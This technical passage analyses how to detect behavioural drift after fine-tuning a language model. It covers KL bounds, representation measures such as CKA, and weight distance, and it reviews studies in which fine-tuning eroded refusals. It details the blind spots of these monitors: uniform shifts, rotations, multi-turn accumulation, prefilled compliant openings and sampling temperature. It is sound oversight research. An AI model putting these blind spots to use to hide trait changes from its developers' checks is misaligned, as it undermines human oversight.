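The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the change in a trait's rate to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 100 percentage points however large the KL becomes. This limit is looser than Pinsker's for small KL values and tighter above about 1.6 nats. The improvement has little practical use, because the limit is already 93 points at 2 nats and 99.7 at 5 nats.

The original, unsimplified formula for kl(p ‖ q) helps much more when a trait is rare. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that this formula always gives a bound at least as tight as its simplified versions do. It also notes that the unknown rate has no closed-form solution but can be computed numerically. The last column of the table shows the results for a trait that the starting model showed in 1% of its answers.

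| KL per response (nats) | Per token, 300-token answer | Largest change, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber | Highest possible rate if it was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0000007 | 1 point | 1.4 points | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.00007 | 10 points | 14 points | 3.6% |
| 0.43 | 0.0014 | 46 points | 59 points | 20% |
| 2 | 0.0067 | no limit | 93 points | 58% |
| 5 | 0.017 | no limit | 99.7 points | 100% |

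At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 11% for a trait that started at 1%, while the original formula gives 3.6%. Most of the traits a developer worries about are rare in the starting model, so this column is usually the relevant one. Using it requires the starting rate, which nobody has measured for an unlisted trait. A developer can still conclude that any trait the starting model showed in at most 1% of answers appears in at most 3.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

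Each direction of KL gives a valid limit, so a developer who has measured both can use the stricter one. If the starting model never shows a trait, KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) limits the trait's rate in the fine-tuned model to 1 − e^(−KL), or about 2% at 0.02 nats. Lee and colleagues derive this formula for a related case, in which a model that learns to imitate answers that all passed a safety filter might still produce some that would fail it.

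### How little drift a serious change needs

Reading the table from right to left gives the smallest drift that a given change requires. A rise from 1% to 20% needs about 0.43 nats per response, or 0.0014 nats per token when spread over 300 tokens.

This KL is a minimum, which a model reaches only if every flattering answer becomes 20 times as probable as before, every other answer becomes about 0.8 times as probable, and the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. Real fine-tuning also changes wording, length and subject knowledge, so a real model that had become this much more flattering would normally show a larger KL. A measured KL can rule out this change only if it is below the minimum.

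Typical drift is far larger than the rise in flattery requires. The median for the 66 pairs that Kishino and colleagues measured was 0.40 bits per byte. An English answer of 300 tokens is roughly 1,200 bytes, so the same rate of drift would amount to 480 bits, or about 330 nats, per answer. The rise in flattery requires less than 1/700 of that, or about 0.0005 bits per byte. Late in pretraining, two checkpoints of one model taken 1,000 steps apart typically differ by about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, and even the low end is about twenty times what the rise in flattery requires.

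This is only an order-of-magnitude comparison, because the figure of 0.40 comes from documents instead of chat answers, and from a shortcut that may well overstate the KL. But the conclusion would hold even if the true drift were a hundred times smaller, at 3.3 nats per answer. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit at that value, and the exact calculation would allow a trait to rise from 1% to about 82%. Amini and colleagues directly measured a per-response KL of 6.76 in a small model that had learned to write favourable film reviews, which also supports the conclusion.

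The bound is therefore unlikely to rule out a meaningful trait change after an ordinary fine-tune. It can do so after a very light one, such as a few steps at a low learning rate, or for a change the developer believes is harmless and wants to check.

### Large drift with no change in the trait

A small KL means that every trait is nearly as common as it was before fine-tuning, but a large KL does not mean that any particular trait has become more or less common. This follows from the relation that Lee and colleagues write out, in which the KL among answers with the trait, and among answers without it, can grow without limit while the trait's rates in the two models, p and q, stay equal.

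A simple change in habit can produce a large KL value without making the model any more or less honest. Suppose a fine-tuned model ends every answer with "I hope this helps", which the starting model did 1% of the time. The KL is then at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats per response, more than ten times the minimum for the rise in flattery. If the fine-tuned model always replies in French to English questions, and the starting model did so once in a million answers, the KL is at least 13.8 nats. If the fine-tuned model always carries on at a point where the starting model would have stopped with 95% probability, that choice alone contributes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, not counting anything the extra paragraph adds.

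Such changes occur in real training. Meng and colleagues link the late rise in divergence in their mathematics models to changes in how the models format the final result and when they stop. Their list of strongly diverging tokens also includes common function words.

A developer can remove some of this drift before measuring, for example by training a comparison model on harmless answers in the same format. But no correction makes large drift proof that a trait has changed. Experiments are needed to show whether large drift tends to accompany a change of character in practice.

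### Conditions on the guarantee

The bound applies only to the prompts used to compute the KL. Lee and colleagues note the same limitation in their own results, which do not establish that behaviour is preserved on a different distribution of prompts. Even on the tested prompts, the bound limits only the average change, so a few prompts could show a larger one.

A prompt can also include the start of a compliant answer, which some attackers write so that the model will continue from it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a model may almost always refuse when it writes an answer from the beginning, yet rarely be able to return to a refusal once it is partway into a compliant answer. A change in this ability would have little effect on an ordinary KL measurement. Suppose that after a certain opening, the starting model returned to a refusal 99% of the time and the fine-tuned model does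 so 1% of the time, and that each model writes that opening itself once in 10,000 answers. This drop may add only 0.00045 nats to the average KL. Testing for it requires measuring KL on continuations of that opening.

The guarantee is also weaker for longer interactions. If a user would respond in the same way to the same words from either model, the KL of a conversation is the sum of the KLs of its turns. At 0.02 nats per turn, ten turns add up to 0.2 nats, which allows a change of up to 32 points in any property of the whole conversation, such as whether the model ever gives in to pressure. For an agent that takes 100 steps, the total is 2 nats, which is too high to place any limit on the change. These figures assume that drift stays at 0.02 nats per turn. Single-question tests don't check this assumption, because prompts in later turns contain the model's own earlier text.

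The bound applies to the true KL, but a developer has only an estimate. When drift is small and evenly spread, the standard deviation of the log-ratio across answers is about √(2 × KL), or 0.2 nats at a KL of 0.02. With 400 answers, the standard error of the estimate is 0.01. A developer who measures 0.02 should therefore allow for a true KL of 0.04, two standard errors higher, which raises the bound from 10 points to 14. Using the exact next-token sum reduces this error, but differences between prompts may increase it.

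Finally, the sampling settings have to match those that users will get. Many applications run a model at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable token. Suppose the starting model gives "No" a probability of 51% and "Brilliant" 49%, and fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities. The KL is 0.0008 nats, which limits the change at temperature 1 to 2 percentage points, exactly the change that occurs. At temperature 0, however, the model goes from never opening with "Brilliant" to always doing so.

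## Comparing internal representations

A developer with both models' weights can compare their internal activations as well as their output probabilities. Each model produces its activations in a single pass over the prompts, without generating any text, so sampling settings and answer length don't affect the result.

### Layers and activations

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it on. A final step turns the last list into probabilities for the next token. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, has 36 layers, each producing 2,048 activations per token.

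To compare the two models, the developer gives them the same prompts, chooses a layer and a token position, and records one list of numbers per prompt from each model. The position is often the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. With 300 prompts, this gives two tables of 300 rows and 2,048 columns, X for the starting model and Y for the fine-tuned one. A representation measure reduces the two tables to a single number for that layer.

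### Four measures

Mean activation shift is the distance between the two models' average activations:

mean activation shift = ‖ average row of Y − average row of X ‖

The bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is zero if the averages are equal and has no upper limit. Activations are often much larger in the last layers, so raw values from different layers aren't comparable. Dividing by the length of the starting model's average row is a simple correction.

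Average cosine change is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. For a single prompt, the change is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes, and 1 if they are at right angles.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how the two models arrange the prompts relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. The first step is to centre the data, by subtracting from every column its own average. Then:

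CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The superscript ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns, and the bars again mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. One can also compute the same score by tabulating the similarity between every pair of prompts, separately for each model, and taking the cosine between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often use 1 − CKA as a distance.

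Neighbourhood preservation depends only on which prompts are close together. For each prompt, the developer finds the k nearest other prompts in the starting model and the k nearest in the fine-tuned one, then computes the share of neighbours that appear in both groups. The average share is 1 if every prompt keeps the same neighbours. With 1,000 prompts and k = 10, two unrelated arrangements would score about 0.01.

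### What each measure ignores

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first depends on the topic, and the second is higher when the user's work is good. The starting model gives these values for four prompts:

- good business plan: (2, 4)
- bad business plan: (2, 2)
- good computer code: (6, 4)
- bad computer code: (6, 2)

The table shows how the four measures respond to six possible changes, with k = 1 for the neighbours.

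| Change after fine-tuning | Mean activation shift | Average cosine change | Linear CKA | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second number rises by 3 for every prompt | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 100% |
| Second number rises by 3 for business plans only | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 100% |
| Both numbers double | 5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| All four points make a quarter-turn around their average | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 100% |
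| Second number becomes 3 for every prompt | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 100% |
| Bad business plan and good code change places | 0 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0% |

In the first row, fine-tuning has made the model treat all work as better than it is. Linear CKA stays at exactly 1 because centring removes any constant that fine-tuning adds to the activations for every prompt. Neighbourhood preservation also misses the change, since the distances between prompts' activations stay the same, but mean activation shift detects it in full.

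Mean activation shift has the opposite weakness. It is zero in the last three rows, because movements in different directions cancel in the average.

The fifth row is perhaps the most worrying for a backstop, because no measure moves far even though the model no longer distinguishes good work from bad at all. CKA falls only to 0.97 because its formula squares the spread of the data in each direction, which here makes differences between topics count sixteen times as much as differences in quality. A trait that depends on a small internal distinction could therefore disappear with little effect on the score.

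Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA insensitive to rotation, as the fourth row shows. They wanted to compare networks trained from different random starting weights, which can hold the same information with their neurons in a different order. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation, so a score that changed under rotation would make two equivalent networks look different. They also wanted the score to stay the same under uniform scaling, as in the third row.

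A fine-tuned model, though, starts from an existing model's weights rather than random ones. It inherits that model's neurons in the same order, and its later layers depend on specific neurons having specific values. If fine-tuning rotates the activations at one layer and the later layers don't adjust, the model's answers change even though CKA at that layer remains 1.

Kornblith and colleagues rejected measures that also ignore stretching and skewing, such as canonical correlation analysis. They proved that such measures can't distinguish between representations when there are at least as many activations as examples. A test with 300 prompts and 2,048 activations easily meets that condition.

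### How many prompts CKA needs

Linear CKA still works when activations outnumber prompts, but the score can be too high. If the two activation tables held only independent random noise, with n prompts and d activations, CKA would be about d / (d + n). This is 0.87 for 300 prompts and 2,048 activations, and 0.17 for 10,000 prompts and the same number of activations. The score is inflated because CKA compares tables of similarities between prompts, and both tables include each prompt's similarity to itself. With few prompts, these entries make up much of the total.

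Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, so the error is usually smaller than it is for noise. But it still makes the models look more alike than they are, so an alarm could miss real drift. The 2020 paper *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* describes a correction that sets each item's similarity to itself to zero. It also computes CKA in small batches, which helps when the activations don't fit in memory.

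*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that, for image models, linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images. A version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000 and depended more on the choice of images. Comparing unrelated image models may take more data than comparing a chat model with its own fine-tune, so these figures aren't a rule for drift checks. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the prompts would show whether a given score is stable.

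### A trait as an added direction

The first row of the worked example resembles how some researchers model a change of trait. They look for a direction in activation space, a fixed list of numbers that makes a behaviour more likely when added to the activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusing requests, and Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a similar one across several models with emergent misalignment.

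Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used this approach to study a side effect of harmless training. They fine-tuned the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in maths, code and general reasoning. After training, the smaller model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the larger one fulfilled 25%, up from 13%.

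To find a safety direction, the researchers took 520 harmful prompts and paired each one once with a standard refusal and once with a compliant answer. They recorded the starting model's activations at the end of each version, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along this direction. In the 7B model, the activations moved away from refusal in all five layers the researchers examined most closely, by 7.08 on average.

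This measurement requires someone to name the trait, so it isn't an overall drift measure. However, mean activation shift limits how large it can be, because the average activation can't move further along any one direction than it moves in total. A small shift at a layer therefore means the average moved little along every trait direction at that layer, including directions nobody has identified. Unlike the KL bound, this limit doesn't restrict how much behaviour can change, because a small movement might be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

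Adding a constant is also a simplification. Fine-tuning usually moves the activations for some prompts further than for others, as in the second row of the example, and CKA then falls below 1. Later layers can also make a uniform shift uneven. In practice, CKA may therefore detect a trait change, but its value doesn't indicate how far the activations moved in the trait's direction.

In the 3B model, some layers moved towards refusal along the safety direction and others moved away from it, so a signed average alone would have hidden nearly all of the movement. Across the seven layers of interest, the signed average was only −0.013, while the average size of the movement was 0.47.

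Zhu and colleagues tested whether the movement mattered by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty on it. In the 7B model, penalising the five layers cut the harmful rate from 25% to 11%. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers almost eliminated the movement there, but the harmful rate only fell from 20% to 19% because the activations in later layers still moved. The model would have looked nearly restored to a developer who measured drift only in those seven layers. Extending the penalty to 14 layers lowered the rate to 10%.

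Zhu and colleagues also report that movement along the direction correlated with behaviour on individual prompts. Among prompts whose harmfulness score changed, the correlation was 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. They interpret this as more harm where the activations moved further from refusal. Movement away from refusal counts as negative, so the positive correlations fit that reading only if they subtracted the later harmfulness score from the earlier one. They don't specify the order of subtraction.

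### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Zhu and colleagues needed a way to choose which layers to penalise. They computed linear CKA between the starting and fine-tuned models on 300 harmful prompts, then again on 300 ordinary instructions, and divided one distance by the other:

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means the model's arrangement of harmful prompts changed more than its arrangement of harmless ones. Comparing the two helps separate a change in safety from the general effects of learning a new answer format.

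| Model and layer (counted from 0) | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |

The last layer of the 3B model drifted most, but by almost the same amount on both kinds of prompt. Layer 23 drifted much less overall but had the highest ratio of drift between the two kinds. Layer 6 had nearly as high a ratio, which the researchers dismiss as noise because its drift was close to zero on both. Anyone using such a ratio as an alarm would also need to set a minimum amount of drift.

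The ratio has the same main weakness as CKA. CKA centres the activations for the harmful prompts on their own average, so if fine-tuning moved them all from refusal towards compliance by the same amount, CKA on those prompts would still be 1 and the ratio would be zero. Computing CKA on the harmful and harmless prompts together would reveal the change, because the activations for the harmful prompts would have moved relative to those for the harmless ones. Mean activation shift on the harmful prompts would also reveal it.

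The researchers used the ratio to find layers in models they already knew had become more harmful. Using it to decide whether a model has changed would require ratios from fine-tunes that left safety intact to compare against. Harmful requests also differ from ordinary instructions in topic and style, so the ratio could exceed 1 even if the model refuses as readily as before.

### Similar drift, different damage

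The most direct test of whether these measures predict a change in performance is in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, May 2026), a single-author preprint. Tonmoy set out to produce models with similar drift from different kinds of training. He used text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar passages. These models don't write answers, and the tests measured search quality instead of character.

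The main starting model was E5-base-v2, an encoder that its developers had trained contrastively, moving a question's vector closer to that of its matching passage and further from those of other passages. Tonmoy continued this training in some versions. In others, he trained the model to fill in hidden words, a task that doesn't directly reward good search results. Most versions used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them.

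He also made some versions by adding random noise to all the weights, and others by adding a random correction to the same layers as the contrastive LoRA correction, scaled to match its size in each layer. For each version, he computed linear CKA and neighbourhood preservation with k = 10 on a fixed set of questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The last two columns give the change in search quality, in percentage points, on MS MARCO and on NFCorpus, a medical collection.

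| Change to E5 | Neighbourhood preservation | Linear CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correction, same size as contrastive LoRA | 0.973 | 0.9998 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive training of all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia, LoRA | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
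| Hidden words, MS MARCO, LoRA | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The figures for the trained versions are averages over three runs with different random seeds, and the runs agreed closely. Among these versions, CKA ranged only from 0.81 to 0.88, while the drop on MS MARCO ranged from about 2 to 10 points. Hidden-word training did about the same damage with MS MARCO passages as with Wikipedia, so the choice of text was not the cause. Tonmoy registered this comparison and his predictions before running it.

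However, the match in drift is only approximate. The two damaged versions drifted furthest on both measures, and ranking the six versions by CKA gives almost the same order as ranking them by their losses on MS MARCO. With hindsight, an alarm set at a CKA of 0.83 would have flagged only the two damaged versions. The results better support the claim that the size of the drift doesn't indicate the size of the loss. CKA was only 0.03 lower after hidden-word training on Wikipedia than after contrastive training of all weights, but the loss was more than three times as large.

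The random correction was as large as the one learned in contrastive training, but it barely changed the representations. Weight changes of equal norm can therefore change the representations by very different amounts, depending on their direction. The noise experiment doesn't support the same comparison. The abstract describes the noise as matched in size, but according to the methods section, Tonmoy chose the noise level for its effect on neighbourhood preservation.

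A second experiment used BERT, an older encoder originally trained to fill in hidden words. Further training on that task left neighbourhood preservation at 0.84 and improved search quality on NFCorpus by 1.2 points. Contrastive training reduced neighbourhood preservation to 0.32 and improved search quality by 16 points. This time the version that drifted further was much better, so drift alone doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. The hidden-word version had drifted too little for the matched comparison Tonmoy had planned, and he acknowledges that this invalidated the strict form of the test.

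Drift values depended on the texts used to measure them. Replacing the MS MARCO questions with NFCorpus passages lowered CKA for the most damaged E5 version from 0.81 to 0.74, but hardly changed the ranking of the versions. A developer can therefore compare several fine-tunes on one fixed set of prompts, but shouldn't borrow a threshold from a study that used another set.

Tonmoy concludes that these measures are useful for detecting change but predict its effects only when the training objective stays the same. This is a reason to choose benign reference runs with the same objective as the model under test. It is unknown whether the result applies to the character of chat models.

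### Where a model changes and where it matters

Even within one model, the layers that change most may have little to do with the behaviour that changed. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how much layers changed separately from how much they contributed to the changed behaviour. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

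They measured change mainly through attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They computed the average KL divergence between the attention weights before and after fine-tuning for every layer. They also computed linear CKA, which showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

To measure importance, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer depended on each connection between its components. They used calculus to approximate the effect of replacing a connection's normal signal with the signal from a damaged prompt, for example one with the sentiment words masked, without running every replacement. They kept the 400 most important connections and added up their scores in each layer. When they actually replaced the signals in those 400 connections, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with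 44% to 67% for 400 random ones.

Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more widely, and the layers that changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak, but they base this on plots of the layers and give no correlation coefficient. *Every Part Has Its Role*, a study of Llama-3-8B by Iyer and Shani (2026), reports a similar pattern across whole models, where the versions that gained most on other tasks weren't necessarily those whose representations had changed most.

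These were ordinary language tasks, so the results might not hold for honesty or sycophancy. Still, they are a reason not to report only the layer with the largest drift, or only an average across layers that a few active ones dominate. The scale also varies widely between models. The average attention divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and below 1 in Llama-2-7B, so a threshold set on one would be useless on the other.

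A layer's representation can still score a CKA of 1 after a uniform shift or a rotation, so Li and colleagues go too far in describing that score as meaning that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which uses CKA to compare layers within a model, more carefully treats a high score only as evidence of similar geometry. A developer can detect some of the changes CKA misses by measuring mean activation shift and average cosine change at every layer, which takes little extra compute because it uses the same activations.

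## Distance between the weights

Weight distance is the simplest overall drift measure to compute. The developer subtracts the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates the size of the difference.

### The norm of the change

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. For a single matrix, the usual measure is the Frobenius norm of the change, ΔW:

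‖ΔW‖ = √(sum of the squared changes to all the entries)

If fine-tuning changes four weights by 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0, the norm of the change is 0.3. For the whole model, the developer adds up the squared norms of the changes to all the matrices and takes the square root.

Larger models have larger norms, so it helps to divide the distance by the norm of the starting weights. If the four weights began at 3, 1, 0 and 2, their norm was 3.74, and the relative change is 8%. Computing this separately for each layer shows where the change occurred. In a model with 100 matrices of equal size, a 10% change to one of them is a 1% change overall.

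Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, gives relative changes for several groups of released models:

| Training | Change relative to the starting weights |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model to chat model, seven pairs | 1–13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning stage | 9.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training stage | under 0.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | under 0.5% |
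| Qwen2.5 models specialised in code or maths | about 100% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and developers often use it to shape a model's manner. In OLMo 2, a small open model, preference training moved the weights less than one nineteenth as far as supervised fine-tuning did.

### Computing it for LoRA

In LoRA, the correction to each matrix is the product of two thin matrices and a scaling factor:

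ΔW = (α / r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and the developer chooses r and α before training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together have about 131,000 entries, while their product has 16.8 million. The developer can compute the norm of the change without writing out this product. BᵀB and AAᵀ are each only 16 by 16, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖BA‖². The norm of the change is α / r times the square root of that sum.

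The sum of the norms of A and B does not reliably measure how far the model has moved. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the sum would be above zero even for an untrained adapter. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) point out in *Not How Many, But Which* that changing A has no effect on the output while B is zero. The separate norms are also arbitrary later on, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product the same.

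### What the measure does well

Weight distance is measured without prompts, so it can't miss a change just because the developer tested the wrong topic. If a model has learned to flatter only users who mention their investments, its weights must differ from the starting model's, even if no one asks it about investments. The distance also has no sampling error, and if it is exactly zero, the stored weights are identical.

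Subtracting the wrong starting checkpoint gives the wrong distance. Altaf compared the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B with the main published version of its pretrained model and found a cosine of 0.00 between their weights, as if they were unrelated. The real starting model appeared to be a different checkpoint, with a cosine of 0.995. The distance between two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms is about 141% of that norm, so using the wrong file would have hidden the real change of 9.8%. Checking the cosine before subtracting takes little time.

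Rounding is another source of error. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In OLMo 2, 39% of the stored weights didn't change in the preference stage and 52% didn't change in the reinforcement learning stage, and rounding may account for much of the small difference that remains. In Altaf's own first experiments, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77–98% of them never changed because the format rounded the small updates away.

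### From weight distance to KL divergence

Two updates of equal norm can have very different effects on a model's answers. For small changes, a standard approximation shows why. Put all the weight changes into one long list, Δ. Then:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the starting model. For any direction of length 1, it gives the average squared slope of the log-probability along that direction, taken over the model's own answers. This Fisher value measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a step in that direction. The formula has no term proportional to Δ because KL is zero at the starting model and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero. KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) and KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) have the same approximation.

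Suppose two updates both have a norm of 0.1. The first is along a direction with a Fisher value of 100, and the second along one with a value of 0.01:

- First update: ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats
- Second update: ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 nats

The two updates move the weights the same distance, but their KL divergences differ by a factor of 10,000. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a trait's rate to 50 percentage points for the first update and half a point for the second.

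However, a low Fisher value doesn't make a direction safe, because a trait that was rare in the starting model can still grow along it. Suppose one weight adds directly to the score for the word "Brilliant", which the starting model uses to open 1% of its replies. The Fisher value for that weight is low, at 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the model so rarely writes the word. If fine-tuning raises the weight by 3, "Brilliant" goes from 1% of openings to 17%. The true KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) is 0.33 nats, but the formula gives only 0.045 because it holds the model's sensitivity constant as the weight moves.

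The Fisher matrix also depends on the prompts, so converting a weight distance into a KL requires choosing a set of prompts, which measuring weight distance alone does not. For a model with a billion weights, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. A developer could estimate ΔᵀFΔ for one update without storing the matrix, but running both models and measuring the KL directly is usually easier.

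### Equal norms in real models

Altaf tested how much the direction of a weight change matters in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. He added random numbers to each matrix of the pretrained version, scaled so that each matrix changed by the same norm as in the model's real post-training. The pretrained model solved 59.5% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After the random change it solved 4.1%, or 4.8% with a second random draw. The real post-training raised the score to 64.5%.

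This is one small model, but the gap is far too large to be noise. It is also in the opposite direction from the gap in Tonmoy's equal-norm control, where the trained correction damaged a search encoder more than the random one, which barely affected it. A developer therefore can't assume that random changes are more or less harmful than learned ones of the same size.

Sehanobish and Lovering found a similar mismatch between distance and effect when both changes came from training. They froze A and trained only a small, fixed number of entries in B, well under 1% of the adapter. They chose these entries either at random or by taking those with the largest average squared gradients on training examples, which estimate each entry's own Fisher value. They then trained the models on maths problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem.

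Sehanobish and Lovering report that the two versions moved the weights by similar amounts. The table compares their effects. KL is averaged per token over the text of 100 maths problems, and the last three columns give the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a standard test.

| Starting model | KL, random entries | KL, high-Fisher entries | Score before | Score, random | Score, high-Fisher |
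|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.283 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.012 | 0.240 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.008 | 0.154 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 76.0 |

Choosing the entries by their Fisher values produced 19 to 71 times as much KL at a similar distance, and nearly all of the improvement. The study uses the norm of B times α / r, not of the full product BA. Because A stayed frozen at random values, the two norms should be almost proportional, so this hardly affects the comparison. A more serious limit is that the KL was computed only on the problem text, not on the models' own answers.

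The result may also be specific to reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, random entries worked almost as well as chosen ones: Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6% on seven tests with random entries and 62.1% with chosen ones. The paper doesn't compare weight change with output change for those models.

### Weight changes with no effect

Some changes to the weights have no effect on the model's output for any prompt. For example, attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, each use a value matrix V to turn every token's activations into a shorter list of numbers. The head takes a weighted average of these lists, and the output matrix O converts the result back into activations. The two matrices affect the model only through their product, OV, so changing both has no effect if the product stays the same.

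Let R be any rotation of the shorter lists. If V becomes RV and O becomes ORᵀ, the product is:

(ORᵀ)(RV) = OV

The second rotation cancels the first, because RᵀR leaves every list unchanged. For example, a half-turn reverses the sign of every entry in both matrices. Their relative change is then 200%, the most possible without changing their norms, but the model gives every answer the same probability as before, apart from rounding error. In models whose heads share a value matrix, each head's output matrix needs the matching rotation.

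Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a pure rotation of this kind, because the rotation wouldn't reduce the training loss. But software that rearranges a model's weights, for instance before compressing them, might produce one. A large weight distance therefore doesn't prove that a model's behaviour has changed.

### Learning rate, step count and rank

Training settings can also change the norm even when the data stays the same. The total change to a weight is the sum of its updates, and the learning rate scales each update. Suppose a model has a billion weights and each moves by 0.00001 per step for 1,000 steps. If every weight keeps moving in the same direction, the norm is about 316. If each step goes up or down at random, most of the movement cancels and the norm is about 10. Doubling the learning rate doubles both figures.

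Sehanobish and Lovering measured how closely gradients from different steps align at the start of training on maths problems. In three Qwen2.5 models, the average cosine between them was 0.61 to 0.85 for supervised fine-tuning and close to zero for GRPO. With the same learning rate and number of steps, the two methods can therefore move the weights quite different distances.

Rank affects the distance in LoRA because of the scaling factor α / r. Suppose that A stays frozen and training moves every entry of B by the same amount whatever the rank. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 gives B four times as many entries, which doubles the norm of BA. If α stays the same, the scaling factor falls to a quarter, so the distance halves. If the developer raises α in proportion to the rank, as some do, the distance doubles.

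Altaf provides the most direct evidence that the norm can miss what a model has learned. He gave Qwen2.5-0.5B preference training on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated it after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is no better than guessing. The two weight changes were the same size. However, the first model learned only a modest preference, and a stronger one might have produced a larger weight change.

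Comparing norms makes most sense between runs with the same settings. In *Task Alignment*, de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026) found similar norms across tasks in vision models when every fine-tune followed one fixed procedure, and very unequal norms when both the tasks and the procedures differed. They suspect that both differences contributed but didn't test them separately. Comparing against a benign reference run removes the effect of the procedure, but a harmful dataset may still produce the same norm as a harmless one.

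### Why small updates can have side effects

Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights close to those of the starting model doesn't necessarily prevent side effects, as Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They use "fine-tuning spillover" to mean changes in a model's output on inputs that the training wasn't meant to affect, and measure it as half the average squared change.

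Their theorem applies to a model trained by gradient descent on a few examples, with squared error as the loss. It assumes that the weights move so little that the outputs change almost in proportion to them. The argument has three steps:

1. Training can move the weights only along the gradients of the model's outputs on the training examples. Together these directions form the tangent space.
2. To fit the new answers, the weights must move by at least e / s, where e is the total change the training outputs need and s is the most that a step of length 1 can change them.
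3. Any step of length 1 within the tangent space changes the outputs on the other inputs by at least γ on average (as a root mean square). Awasthi and colleagues call γ the tangent-space overlap.

The spillover is therefore at least a constant times (γ × e / s)². If e is 2, s is 4 and γ is 0.5, the weights must move by at least 0.5. If the model's outputs are exactly proportional to its weights, the outputs elsewhere then change by at least 0.25.

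A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent side effects, because the model still has to move as far as the new answers require. The proof relies on the update being small, since this keeps the weights within the tangent space, where every direction has side effects.

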